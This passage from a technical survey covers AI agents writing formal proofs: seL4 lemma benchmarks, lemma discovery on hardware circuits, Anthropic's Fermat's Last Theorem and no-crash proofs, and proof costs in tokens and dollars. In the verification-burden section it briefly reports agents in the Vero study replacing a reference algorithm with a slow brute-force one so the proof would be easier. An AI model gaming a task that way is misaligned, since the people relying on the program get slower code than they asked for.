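Of the 364 proofs, 212 used at least one lemma that LemmaNet discovered. Most lemmas it prepared in advance went unused, while those it produced during a proof were more often useful immediately.

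LemmaNet was the only tool in the comparison to prove 78 of the obligations, and 69 of those proofs used its helper lemmas. In 61 of the 69, the lemmas connected two representations, usually Frama-C's encoding of memory or numbers and the ordinary meaning of the program. Much of this lemma discovery therefore undoes complexity that the verification tool introduced. The work is necessary and people find it tedious, but it is easier than finding loop invariants, which were already in the input. Zhao and colleagues also say that the lemmas LemmaNet prepared in advance rarely needed substantial proofs.

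Looking for lemmas can also hinder a proof. AutoRocq proved 25 obligations that LemmaNet did not. In 12 of these, LemmaNet's new lemmas conflicted with existing definitions, and in seven it spent too long on new lemmas when a suitable one already existed.

### Results on seL4

Early results on seL4's lemmas were poor. He and colleagues report that GPT-4 proved about 20% of a selected set of lemmas in a study called Selene, although nearly 40% of those lemmas have one-line proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-4's best average in the same study as 27%. The two figures probably refer to different settings.

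He and colleagues compared several methods on a larger and harder set of about 2,800 lemmas:

| Method | Lemmas proved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown a few examples (Selene's method) | 5.6% |
| A 7-billion-parameter model trained to write whole proofs | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer, with no language model | 40.3% |
| Step-by-step search, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 70.4% |
| Step-by-step search, 7-billion-parameter model | 77.6% |

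Zhang and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model, AutoReal-Prover, which writes a whole proof without consulting Isabelle along the way. It proved 341 of 660 lemmas, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) shows a model parts of old proofs in which the goals changed in a similar way. This raised success rates on seL4 lemmas by up to 26 percentage points over earlier systems.

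The 77.6% figure overstates the labour saved, because the system mostly proved lemmas with short proofs. The human proofs of those lemmas make up only 36% of the lines in the test set. The system proved about 20% of the 393 lemmas whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. Effort on seL4 was proportional to the number of lines, so 36% is probably a better estimate of how much work the system could have saved.

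He and colleagues also estimate that their system reduces human proof-writing by 80%. They gave the system the beginning of each human proof and measured how much it needed before it could finish. But the estimate counts every lemma equally, regardless of length, and nearly all of the 80% comes from lemmas the system proved without help. Help made little difference to the rest. Supplying the first half of every human proof raised the success rate from 77.6% to only 79.2%, and with the first 90% supplied, the system still failed on 14% of the lemmas.

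None of these results comes from a coding agent like Aria running on one of the strongest models, so they probably understate what agents could now do on seL4.

### Why these tests hardly measure discovery

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers delete a proof but keep the statement and the earlier lemmas, including those stated only for use in this proof.

He et al. give an example from seL4. The lemma is that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers, there are still none after the kernel swaps two capabilities. The human proof has three lines. It replaces the swap with the two write operations that carry it out, then uses an existing lemma that a single write introduces no dangling pointers. The proof is short, and reproducing it is the easy part for an agent, because people had already chosen the invariant and proved the lemma about writes.

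Zhang and colleagues go further and give the model exactly the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. They say openly that they want to test proof writing separately from the search for relevant material. An experiment on 105 of their lemmas shows how much this help is worth:

| Model | Lemmas proved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 |
| Original model, given the relevant lemmas | 6 |
| Trained model | 24 |
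| Trained model, given the relevant lemmas | 57 |

The trained model succeeded more than twice as often when it was given the right lemmas. All of those lemmas already existed, so the improvement measures only how hard it is to find them in a library. Thinking of a lemma that nobody has stated is presumably harder.

The same applies to Aria's perfect score. The 4,257 statements in Iris come from more than ten years of work on how to divide up the subject, and each is a manageable step from those before it. According to the logs, the agent often looked for a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof. This is sensible in a mature library, but a new project has few lemmas to imitate.

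More than half of the proof work specific to seL4 went into invariants. That includes both thinking of them and proving them, and nobody has published how the time was split. If most of the time went into proving them, agents like Aria could already do most of this work. To find out, researchers would have to delete the supporting lemmas and invariants along with the proofs, then ask an agent to prove the main theorem.

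### Tests in which the agent has to find the lemma

*Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on hardware designs. Each of the 110 tasks gives a language model a circuit and a property the circuit should always have. The model has to suggest auxiliary lemmas that make the property inductive, and an automatic tool checks whether they do.

One of the circuits is an arbiter, which decides which of two devices may use a shared resource. The property to prove is that if device 0 has the resource while device 1 is asking for it, device 1 gets it next. When both devices are asking and at least one has the resource, the circuit reverses both grants. If both had it at once, both would lose it and the property would fail. As in the printer example, the proof needs a lemma, such as "the two devices never have the resource at the same time", to exclude that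 state. Every setup that Peled and colleagues tried found a lemma that works.

Of the 110 tasks, 92 were solved by at least one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 88. The total of 92 slightly overstates the models' ability, because about 16 of the tasks also served as worked examples in the prompts, and the models copied those lemmas. Excluding those tasks, the success rate is still about 80%.

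The unsolved tasks suggest that lemmas are harder to find when a small change to a program requires an extra lemma, for example about overflow or a variable with no starting value, and when a property spans three or more time steps. The models failed on all three properties of the second kind. In a few other cases, a model found the right lemma but the checking tool ran out of time.

Established hardware tools also search for such lemmas automatically. Peled and colleagues selected 31 tasks that at least one of three leading tools couldn't solve within ten minutes. The language models solved 22 of these, including one that none of the three tools could solve in an hour. The models also failed on some tasks that one of the tools solved in under a second, so the methods complement each other.

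These results are more encouraging than those of Klaus and colleagues, who saw no agent find a loop invariant. The tasks may explain the difference. Peled's circuits are small, and a model can suggest dozens of lemmas because an automatic tool discards the bad ones and tries combinations of the rest. In the Lean project, an invariant was useful only if someone could also write its proof.

### Whole developments

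Projects that start without a list of lemmas are a better test of whether an agent can both find lemmas and complete proofs, though they have no control group. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that an agent can produce a huge number of lemmas when published mathematics provides a rough outline to follow, but software projects seldom have such an outline.

The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used AI agents to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data, for example by using one after the data no longer exists. A proof that it works has to cover every program it accepts, so it needs invariants about how references behave as a program runs. The development was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days. Doing it by hand would have taken an estimated five to six months. The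 agents still needed human insight, so the result doesn't show that they could have completed the proof without an expert.

If the estimate is right, the agents made the work four or five times faster. The gain would be much larger if measured by lines, because one person working at the seL4 team's rate would take nearly three years to write 39,000 lines. The estimate of five to six months therefore probably assumes that a person working by hand would have written a much shorter proof.

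## The size of two large AI-written proof projects

Anthropic published two projects in the autumn of 2026 that are much larger than Sergey's 39,000 lines. In September it released Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In October it announced proofs that 239 programs never crash, and these proofs are many times longer in total. Much of this length has little to do with how hard the claims are. Some of the text is boilerplate, some repeats other parts word for word, and some exists because Claude was reasoning about machine code instead of C.

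### Turning crash tests into theorems

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a function that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to the library.

These tests suit formal verification because they already imply a specification: whatever the bytes are, nothing should go wrong. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs by Claude, made in collaboration with a company called Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim for each entry point is roughly this:

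```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
  the compiled program, run on x, exits normally,
  with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

A memory-safety error is a mistake such as writing past the end of an array. An assertion is a check that the programmers put into the code. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

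The theorem is about a model of a computer in which a single-threaded program runs on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a formal description of how Linux behaves. RISC-V processors have a fairly simple set of instructions. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose proof checker accepted them, and the whole project took a few weeks.

The failed attempts were useful too, because an attempt to prove that a program never crashes must fail if the program has a bug that crashes it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, for which Claude also prepared fixes. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

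Some of the theorems are therefore about repaired programs and would be false for the versions people were using. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications of programs for which it had no proof. The 239 figure includes only successes, so it isn't a success rate.

The theorem also doesn't show that the output is right. An XML reader that rejected every file would satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover programs with several threads, libraries that the program loads while it runs, or faulty hardware. The proof is about the RISC-V version, but most people who use these libraries run them on other kinds of processor, where the compiler produces different machine code that the proof doesn't cover.

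The same project included two stronger claims. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The proof doesn't show that the description is accurate, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, so they differed on up to about 850 programs. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases.

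### 180 million lines or a billion?

Published totals for the Rocq proofs range from 180 million lines to a billion. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET both give the lower figure. OpenNET adds that a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions took about 600,000 lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions "a billion lines of Rocq" in passing and links to Anthropic's announcement.

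The figure for a single program makes it possible to check:

```
239 programs × 600,000 lines   =  143 million lines
180 million lines / 239        =  about 750,000 lines per program
1 billion lines / 239          =  about 4.2 million lines per program
```

The first result is fairly close to 180 million, especially if a few programs were much larger than the typical one. For the total to reach a billion lines, the average proof would have to be seven times as long as OpenNET's figure. So 180 million is almost certainly right for the finished proofs, though Keles may have counted something else, such as discarded attempts.

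That is still about 1,100 times the 165,000 lines people wrote for seL4's two refinement proofs. At the seL4 team's pace, writing it would have taken around 13,000 person-years. But each of the 239 claims is far weaker than seL4's, which rules out more than crashes.

### Why proofs about machine code are so long

OpenNET's figures come to 33 lines of proof for every machine instruction. A single line of C shows where some of them go. Suppose a is an array whose elements take up four bytes each:

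```
in C:              a[i] = 0

on the machine:    t := 4 × i
                   t := a + t
                   write 0 to the four bytes that start at address t
```

In C, the main thing to prove is that i is smaller than the length of the array. In machine code, the proof also has to show that neither calculation overflows, that the four bytes belong to the array, and that the write changes nothing else, including other variables and the function's return address. Many formal models of C treat separate variables as separate objects, so most of this last requirement follows without extra proof. In machine code, memory is one long row of bytes, so the proof has to show that two regions of it don't overlap.

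Invariants get longer for the same reason. An invariant such as "i is at most n" has to refer to the registers or stack positions that hold i and n at that point in the code.

The other reason is that the proof covers the entire process, from its first instruction until it exits. A static binary contains its own copy of every library function it uses, such as the code that allocates memory, and the theorem would be false if any of that code could crash. This makes the usual proof-to-code ratio very high for a small library. If the library has 500 lines of C and its binary is the size OpenNET describes, the ratio is 1,200, compared with 19 for seL4, but most of the proof would be about code outside those 500 lines. Since every binary has its own copy of the memory allocator, similar lemmas may well recur from one proof to the next.

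The proofs are longer, but the user has less to trust. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that a proof about the binary holds even if the compiler has bugs, and that one model of the processor covers programs from many languages and compilers. Leip's team did this for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Keles agrees about the advantages but thinks they solve only a small part of the problem, because the formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux are large and need checking too.

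*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean about the machine code of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation. Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics, which a person would have to read. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but it's still five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. The claims are also much more ambitious than the absence of crashes, and include, for example, that secrets in the protocol's opening handshake stay secret.

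### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains no machine code, and its specification takes one line. The proof's length comes from the mathematics and from how the agents organised their work.

Claude followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995. The argument starts by supposing that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution. From that solution one can construct an elliptic curve (a curve given by a cubic equation) known as the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a kind of function with many symmetries. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that the curve also corresponds to a much simpler type of modular form, called level 2. But there are no suitable modular forms of level 2, so the solution can't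 exist. Each step depends on other deep theorems, which the proof also had to include.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents made some early progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

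The successful attempt used Prove2Me, the platform from Columbia University. Work on the platform is divided into cards, each of which holds the statement of one theorem and, once found, its proof. The cards form a graph in which each theorem links to the ones its proof uses. An agent that had lost track of its task or had just started could look at the graph to see which statements still needed a proof.

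Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files. To check a proof of theorem A that uses theorem B, Lean needs only the statement of B. One agent could therefore prove A while another was still working on B, and Lean didn't have to compile the whole project each time. Every card has a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for existing theorems and avoid proving them again.

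Anthropic credits the platform with the success, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison of a few attempts, which doesn't separate the platform's effect from everything else that changed. The explanation is still plausible, because each feature addresses one way the earlier attempts failed. Researchers at Anthropic later used Prove2Me with three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

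### False lemmas

Working on A before anyone has proved B risks wasted effort, as in the stack-machine proof, because B may be false. On Prove2Me, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early.

The reviewers made mistakes too. About an hour and a half before the project ended, another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved. Claude had concluded that two maps, F and G, must be equal because multiplying their results by a number r makes them equal. This reasoning can fail, as it does on a twelve-hour clock. Doubling 1 o'clock gives 2, and doubling 7 o'clock gives 14, which is also 2, but 1 and 7 are different hours. Claude rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction.

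Earlier that day, one reviewer had argued that another lemma was true, but a second reviewer found a counterexample by calculating a case. Nobody had yet written a proof that depended on the lemma.

The agents were also poor at predicting how much work a lemma would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients. They finished the part they needed that night. An agent expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an older proof already contained the hard part in a different form. But one lemma that was estimated to take "days" turned out to need Ribet's theorem, which was estimated to take months.

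The run produced about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. It took about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. That comes to about 570 tokens for each line that isn't boilerplate. A line of Lean is far shorter than that, so most of the tokens must have gone into reasoning, reviews and failed attempts.

### How Anthropic checked the result

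The platform marked the whole theorem as proved within seconds of the last open card closing. A Claude agent told the team that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The caution was justified, because Prove2Me checks each card separately. If the proof of A uses B and the proof of B uses A, each proof is valid assuming the other theorem, so both cards would pass even though neither theorem has been proved. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the graph has no cycles and that every chain of theorems ends in something already proved in Mathlib.

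The team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. The build fails if any proof has a gap or if the final theorem depends on axioms besides Lean's three standard ones. It also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. The finished proof also passed comparator, which used a reference file for the statement, and a version of nanoda slightly modified to run faster.

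Claude derived Mathlib's statement, which mentions none of the thousands of definitions that Claude wrote along the way. If one of those definitions is peculiar, the theorems that mention it may mean less than their names suggest, but the meaning of the final statement doesn't change.

### Lines per page

There are about 18 local lemmas for each theorem in the proof:

```
533,000 local lemmas / 29,511 theorems   =  18
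13 million lines / 29,511 theorems       =  440 lines
13 million lines / 129 pages             =  101,000 lines per page
```

The last line uses Anthropic's figure of 129 pages for the 1995 proof, which evidently combines Wiles's paper (109 pages) and the paper by Taylor and Wiles that followed it in the same journal (20 pages). A hundred thousand lines per page would be an absurdly high de Bruijn factor, but the comparison is unfair.

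The two papers cite the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Langlands and Tunnell without proving them. Mazur's 1977 paper alone is 154 pages long, compared with 129 for the two papers combined, and the main source for Langlands's part is a book. These works rely on others in turn. Claude had to prove everything it needed from these sources that wasn't already in Mathlib. It mainly followed the later exposition, which is also 154 pages long, rather than the two papers line by line.

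Nobody has counted the pages of mathematics that the proof covers. Even if there were 2,000, which seems generous given that Claude needed only special cases of the big theorems, the proof would have more than 5,000 lines per page, excluding boilerplate. The missing literature explains a large part of the length, but not all of it.

### How much of the length was necessary

About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are boilerplate, which is the easiest part to discount. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with human-written Lean and published Claude's answers. By Claude's count, generated preambles make up 31% of the text by file size. They switch off some of Lean's automatic features so that each proof runs in a fixed environment.

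About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. If the same proportion holds for the local lemmas, only about 320,000 of the 533,000 are distinct, or 11 for each theorem. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Verbatim copies make up about a fifth of all the lines in the proof files.

The duplication follows from the design that made the project work. Agents could find and reuse any theorem that had its own card, but the small lemmas inside a proof file could only be used in that file. An agent that needed one elsewhere had to rewrite or copy it. People writing a library would notice the repetition by the third or fourth time and move the lemma somewhere everybody could use it, but for agents it was probably quicker to repeat it.

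If the boilerplate and the copies don't overlap, removing both would leave roughly 8 million lines, still more than three times the size of Mathlib. Some of what remains is probably repetition in different words, which a search for exact copies can't find.

The most useful part of the remainder is background that Mathlib lacked. Claude had to build the theory of modular curves, Hecke algebras, Galois representations and several other subjects before it could even state many of the theorems it needed. It adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. One is Buzzard's at Imperial College London, which has funding until 2029 and for now assumes some of the results from the 1980s that Claude proved.

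So better organisation would have removed a large share of the length, though it isn't clear that this would have been worth the trouble. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that once a statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what the proof contains. Langley allows for exceptions, such as a proof complicated enough to make the checking software use vast amounts of memory.

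### How long checking takes

Claude's proof comes fairly close to that exception. Building it from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. That is at most 563 core-hours, or just over a minute of one core's time per theorem. The build is short compared with the eleven days it took to write the proof. A university department could repeat the check, but an ordinary laptop couldn't do so in any reasonable time.

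Lean normally stops when a step takes too much computation. The project's general limit was already 20 times the default, and about 11,700 of Claude's files also set their own limits, some at 2,000 times the default and a few with no limit at all. Mathlib has five lines that do anything comparable. Its contributors have good reason to keep proofs quick to check, since everybody who works on the library has to wait for them. Claude's agents had less reason to, because each proof only had to pass once.

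### Whether Mathlib could accept the proof

After looking at the proof, Buzzard called such AI-written work "robust enough to be built upon". Claude itself judged that Mathlib couldn't accept it in its present form. These judgments are compatible because tens of thousands of theorems in the proof do build on one another, but it is much harder for someone with a different goal to use them.

Part of the trouble is presentation. More than 900 of the files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, while Mathlib has two such files. The lemmas have machine-made names, and Anthropic removed all the comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with the agents' bookkeeping. Even Claude had trouble following the argument's overall structure. Mazur published two proofs that could have supplied one of the main steps. Five hours after Claude finished that step, a human reviewer's remark prompted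 it to reread its own statements to work out which proof it had followed.

Agents could probably fix the names and the file lengths, but the lack of generality is a deeper problem. Claude proved special versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Langlands and Tunnell, each just strong enough for this one argument. Mathlib's maintainers want the general theorem, proved once, so that anyone can apply it. Claude's version of Ribet's theorem, for example, might not cover a different curve. According to the project's documentation, none of these results should be cited as a formalisation of the classical theorem.

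A general version can also be much harder to prove. On the fourth day, Claude found that a lemma about a broad class of elliptic curves needed the full strength of Ribet's theorem, although there was a shortcut for the Frey curve. The shortcut is sensible for anyone who wants to prove only Fermat's Last Theorem, but it leaves less for the next project to reuse.

Even a tidy, general version would have to wait for a reviewer, because Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting as of mid-2026. Mathlib's rules also require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. A careful reader covering 1,000 lines a day, which would be very fast, would need about 22 years to read 8 million lines. Claude suggested that people lead the work of adding the missing subjects to Mathlib, using Claude's files as a reference and not copying them.

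## What a proof costs in tokens and money, at first and after each change

For AI-written proofs, tokens and the money they cost are a better measure of cost than line counts, because an agent can copy one lemma into more than 300 files. Researchers published many such prices in 2026, but most are for proving statements that somebody had already written down.

### Verification burden

Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer who works on AI safety, asks everyone who publishes AI-written proofs to report the verification burden, which is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. If an agent uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. For the seL4 kernel it was about five, because the proof took 11 person-years and development took 2.2. Effort can be measured in tokens, dollars or working time, as long as both figures use the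 same unit. The effort of writing includes only what it takes to produce a program that passes basic tests.

To measure the burden for AI, Dougherty would fix the model, the proof assistant and the other tools, then run two agents. The first writes a program from a specification. The second gets the same specification and the finished program, and proves the program correct. The researchers count the tokens each agent uses, including those spent on failed attempts, and take the ratio of the two counts. Since the ratio probably varies a lot, they should repeat this on many tasks and publish the spread as well as the median.

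If AI agents have the same ratio of proof effort to programming effort as the seL4 team, proving an AI's code correct will take five times as much computing as writing it. Nobody knows yet whether they do, because most published results don't give separate figures for the program and the proof. Tests of proof agents usually supply the program. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), for example, fixed every program before their tests began in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, so they didn't measure the computing needed to write it. Other researchers report a single total for program and proof. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) does compare the two, and reports preliminary experiments in which the agent writing proofs used substantially more tokens than the agent writing code.

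The two costs are also hard to separate when one agent writes both the program and the proof, because it can choose a program that is easy to prove. *Vero* (2026) identified at least five cases of this. In one, agents replaced the reference algorithm with 164 lines that try every possible ordering and keep the lowest-cost one. This made the proof easier, but the program may run much more slowly. Across the five cases, agents proved all 250 specifications when they could choose the program, compared with 201 for the original programs.

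*SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether agents can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, comes closer to measuring how many tokens a proof takes. Once agents had a formal specification, requiring a proof changed their token use by less than 6%. But the agents were already using the verifier when no proof was required, so this comparison leaves out most of the tokens used for proving.

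### Three programs and two very different bills

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) gives unusually detailed prices. Djinnlang is a language in which people write only specifications. An AI agent writes the program and the proof in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The agent must also prove that the specification allows only one output for each input, so that the agent cannot choose what the program computes.

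For example, the specification for the largest number in a list requires that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. If two results satisfied this, neither could be larger than the other, so they would be equal. The agent has to prove this small lemma as well as the correctness of its program.

Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. These are the figures for the first version that passed verification:

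| Program | Lines of specification | Model | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | Claude | 303 | 929 | $51 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 348 | $4.31 |
| Compressor | 81 | Claude | 448 | 2,339 | $236 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 206 | $8.87 |
| Interpreter | 166 | Claude | 257 | 655 | $73 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 187 | 395 | $3.02 |

Each model then had one round to make its programs faster. With that round included, GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost $47, while Claude took 21 hours and cost $1,026. More than half of Claude's cost came from speeding up the interpreter. The comparison is rough, because these are list prices (the researchers used subscriptions) and the two sets of logs count cached text differently. The separate figures for GPT-6 Astra add up to only $39.50, not $47.

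GPT-6 Astra's cheaper programs were much slower than Claude's. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's final solver took 48 seconds and Claude's took 0.13. Compressing 4 MB of text took GPT-6 Astra's program 26 seconds and Claude's 0.6. Before the extra round, GPT-6 Astra's solver had not finished after 15 minutes, and its compressor ran out of stack space and crashed on all three test files. Both programs had passed verification, so the proofs evidently don't cover stack space, and the specifications don't set a speed requirement.

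The length of the specification did not predict the price well. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest program had the longest specification, and for the compressor, Claude's proof was 11 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. The price probably depended more on how good a program the agent tried to write.

The first versions cost about 36 cents per line of code with Claude and 5 cents with GPT-6 Astra. People spent at least $362 per line on seL4, but a kernel is far harder to verify than a Sudoku solver.

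A larger test was Djinnlang's own translator, which turns specifications into the statements the agent has to prove. From a 4,088-line specification, GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. It used 1.4 billion tokens, worth about $1,950, or 41 cents per line of code. This is one of the few prices that include finding the lemmas, since it covers 1,549 helper declarations that the model added. Four of the required statements could not be proved because of mistakes in drafts of the specification, which the researchers then corrected.

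### What more money buys

Yao and colleagues gave several agents 427 small verification problems in Lean and raised the spending limit on each problem from $0 to $30. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the model, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a simpler agent proved few more problems beyond about $5 per problem. The researchers' own system, CoCo-Prover, proved 419 of the 427. Those proofs cost $420, about a dollar each.

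At each step, CoCo-Prover selects which goals to work on and sets how much to spend on them. It sends easy goals to ordinary automation, which uses no tokens. For the others, it can prompt a model to write a proof, suggest a helper lemma that several goals could share, or identify why earlier attempts failed.

The helper lemmas saved more than they cost. When Yao and colleagues switched off the part of the system that suggests them, the cost of a sample of 30 problems rose by 42%, and the system proved 27 of the problems instead of all 30. Without a lemma to cite, the model had to derive the same fact again in each attempt. The sample is small, but the result fits what logicians know about proofs without lemmas, which have to repeat the same steps.

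CoCo-Prover completed 23 of 43 larger tasks, each with many related goals from one code repository, while Codex completed one. Better organization can therefore determine whether a proof gets finished at all, as it seems to have done for Fermat's Last Theorem.

A more expensive model doesn't always prove more claims. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 40 claims about how systems behave over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each proved 39 of them within three tries, but Grok cost $51 and Claude cost $214.

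Prices from different papers are hard to compare. *h1* (2026) lists the conventions behind published costs for one set of mathematics competition problems. One team reports its total spending, which has to be divided by the number of problems to get a cost per problem. Another team's early figures count only the problems it solved, and a later figure leaves out attempts made before somebody corrected a faulty statement.

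### The price of seL4's lemmas

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimated what an AI agent would cost on a project the size of seL4. They counted about 70,000 proof goals in the verification, and about 140,000 different goals over the project's whole history, because people often revised them. They priced each goal at $12.60. With 8,700 lines of C, that gives:

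```
 70,000 × $12.60  =  $0.88 million  =  about $100 per line of C
140,000 × $12.60  =  $1.76 million  =  about $200 per line of C
```

Heiser (2009) put the human cost of the original project at $6 million, or $690 per line of code and about $240,000 per person-year. The AI estimate is 15% to 29% of that $6 million. This comparison somewhat understates the savings from AI, because the $6 million paid for 200,000 lines of proof and the seL4 proofs have since grown to more than 600,000. At the team's usual rate, writing that much would take people about 44 person-years and cost roughly $10 million.

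The $12.60 price is the weakest part of the estimate. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) averaged it over several sets of mathematics problems, none of them about software. It is the price per attempt, including the many attempts that produced no proof. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, solved only 55% of the competition problems.

More recent prices for goals about programs vary enormously:

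| Price per goal | What the agent proved | 70,000 goals | Per line of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.90 | Hard goals about small programs, Claude Opus 4.8 (Xu) | $973,000 | $112 |
| $3.90 | The same collection, GPT-5.5 (Xu) | $273,000 | $31 |
| $0.89 | Small Lean programs, Requena's agent with GPT-5.6 Terra (Yao) | $62,000 | $7 |
| $0.18 | Linux kernel code, GPT-6 Sol (Afonso) | $13,000 | $1.50 |

The highest price is more than 75 times the lowest. The first three rows count only successful proofs, and the agent that Afonso and colleagues tested left 40% of its goals unproved. A low average price is of little use if the agent can't prove the remaining goals at any price. None of these agents worked on seL4 itself, where earlier systems proved most of the short lemmas and failed on most of the long ones.

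Even with the right price, the sum would leave out the work of finding the lemmas, because people had already stated all of those goals. If, for illustration, half of the 6.4 person-years spent on seL4's invariants went into thinking of the invariants, that work would have cost about $770,000, nearly as much as the lower estimate for proving all 70,000 goals.

An agent that starts from the final statements also benefits from years of corrections. Klein (2009) reports that the first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half fixed bugs, and the rest made the kernel easier to verify.

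### Which changes break a proof

A proof can break even when the program still does exactly the same thing. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 variants of 185 small Lean programs. Lean confirmed that each variant always gives the same result as the original. They then checked whether the old proof, without any changes, still worked:

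| Edit to the program | Human proofs that survived | AI-written proofs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Store the result under a temporary name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Turn "if c then A else B" into "if not c then B else A" | 67% | 88–100% |
| Swap the two sides of an operation, such as a + b | 18% | 55–61% |
| Move the "else" branch into a new function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Move the whole program into a new function | 2% | 10–25% |

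The ranges cover three models trained to write proofs. The columns cover different sets of programs, but the AI-written proofs also did better overall on the programs the columns have in common.

Programmers routinely move code into new functions, and this change broke nearly every human-written proof. Suppose a proof begins by replacing the function `f` with its definition. If a programmer has moved the code in that definition into a function called `helper`, the replacement produces only a call to `helper`, and the next steps of the proof, which were written for the original code, fail.

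Such failures are often trivial to fix. Mandiga and Li tried changing one name in each proof, which repaired 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. They stress that their survival rates don't measure the cost of maintaining a proof.

Changing what a program does may require new lemmas, as adding the reply capability to seL4 did. Klein could give no general figure for the effort a change takes, because it depends on how many invariants the change affects and how local the change is.

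Xu and colleagues' goal counts give a rough idea of the total. If the history contains 140,000 different goals and the current proofs contain 70,000, people have changed or dropped about one goal for every goal that remains. Verification also saves some maintenance because, as Klein points out, nobody has to fix implementation bugs in a verified kernel, and bug fixes are otherwise among the most frequent changes.

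### What a repair costs

Agents can already repair proofs after real changes. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent that fixes defects in a verified compiler and updates the correctness proof when a fix affects it. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), people extended a verified garbage collector (a program that frees unused memory), and AI helped complete the new proof.

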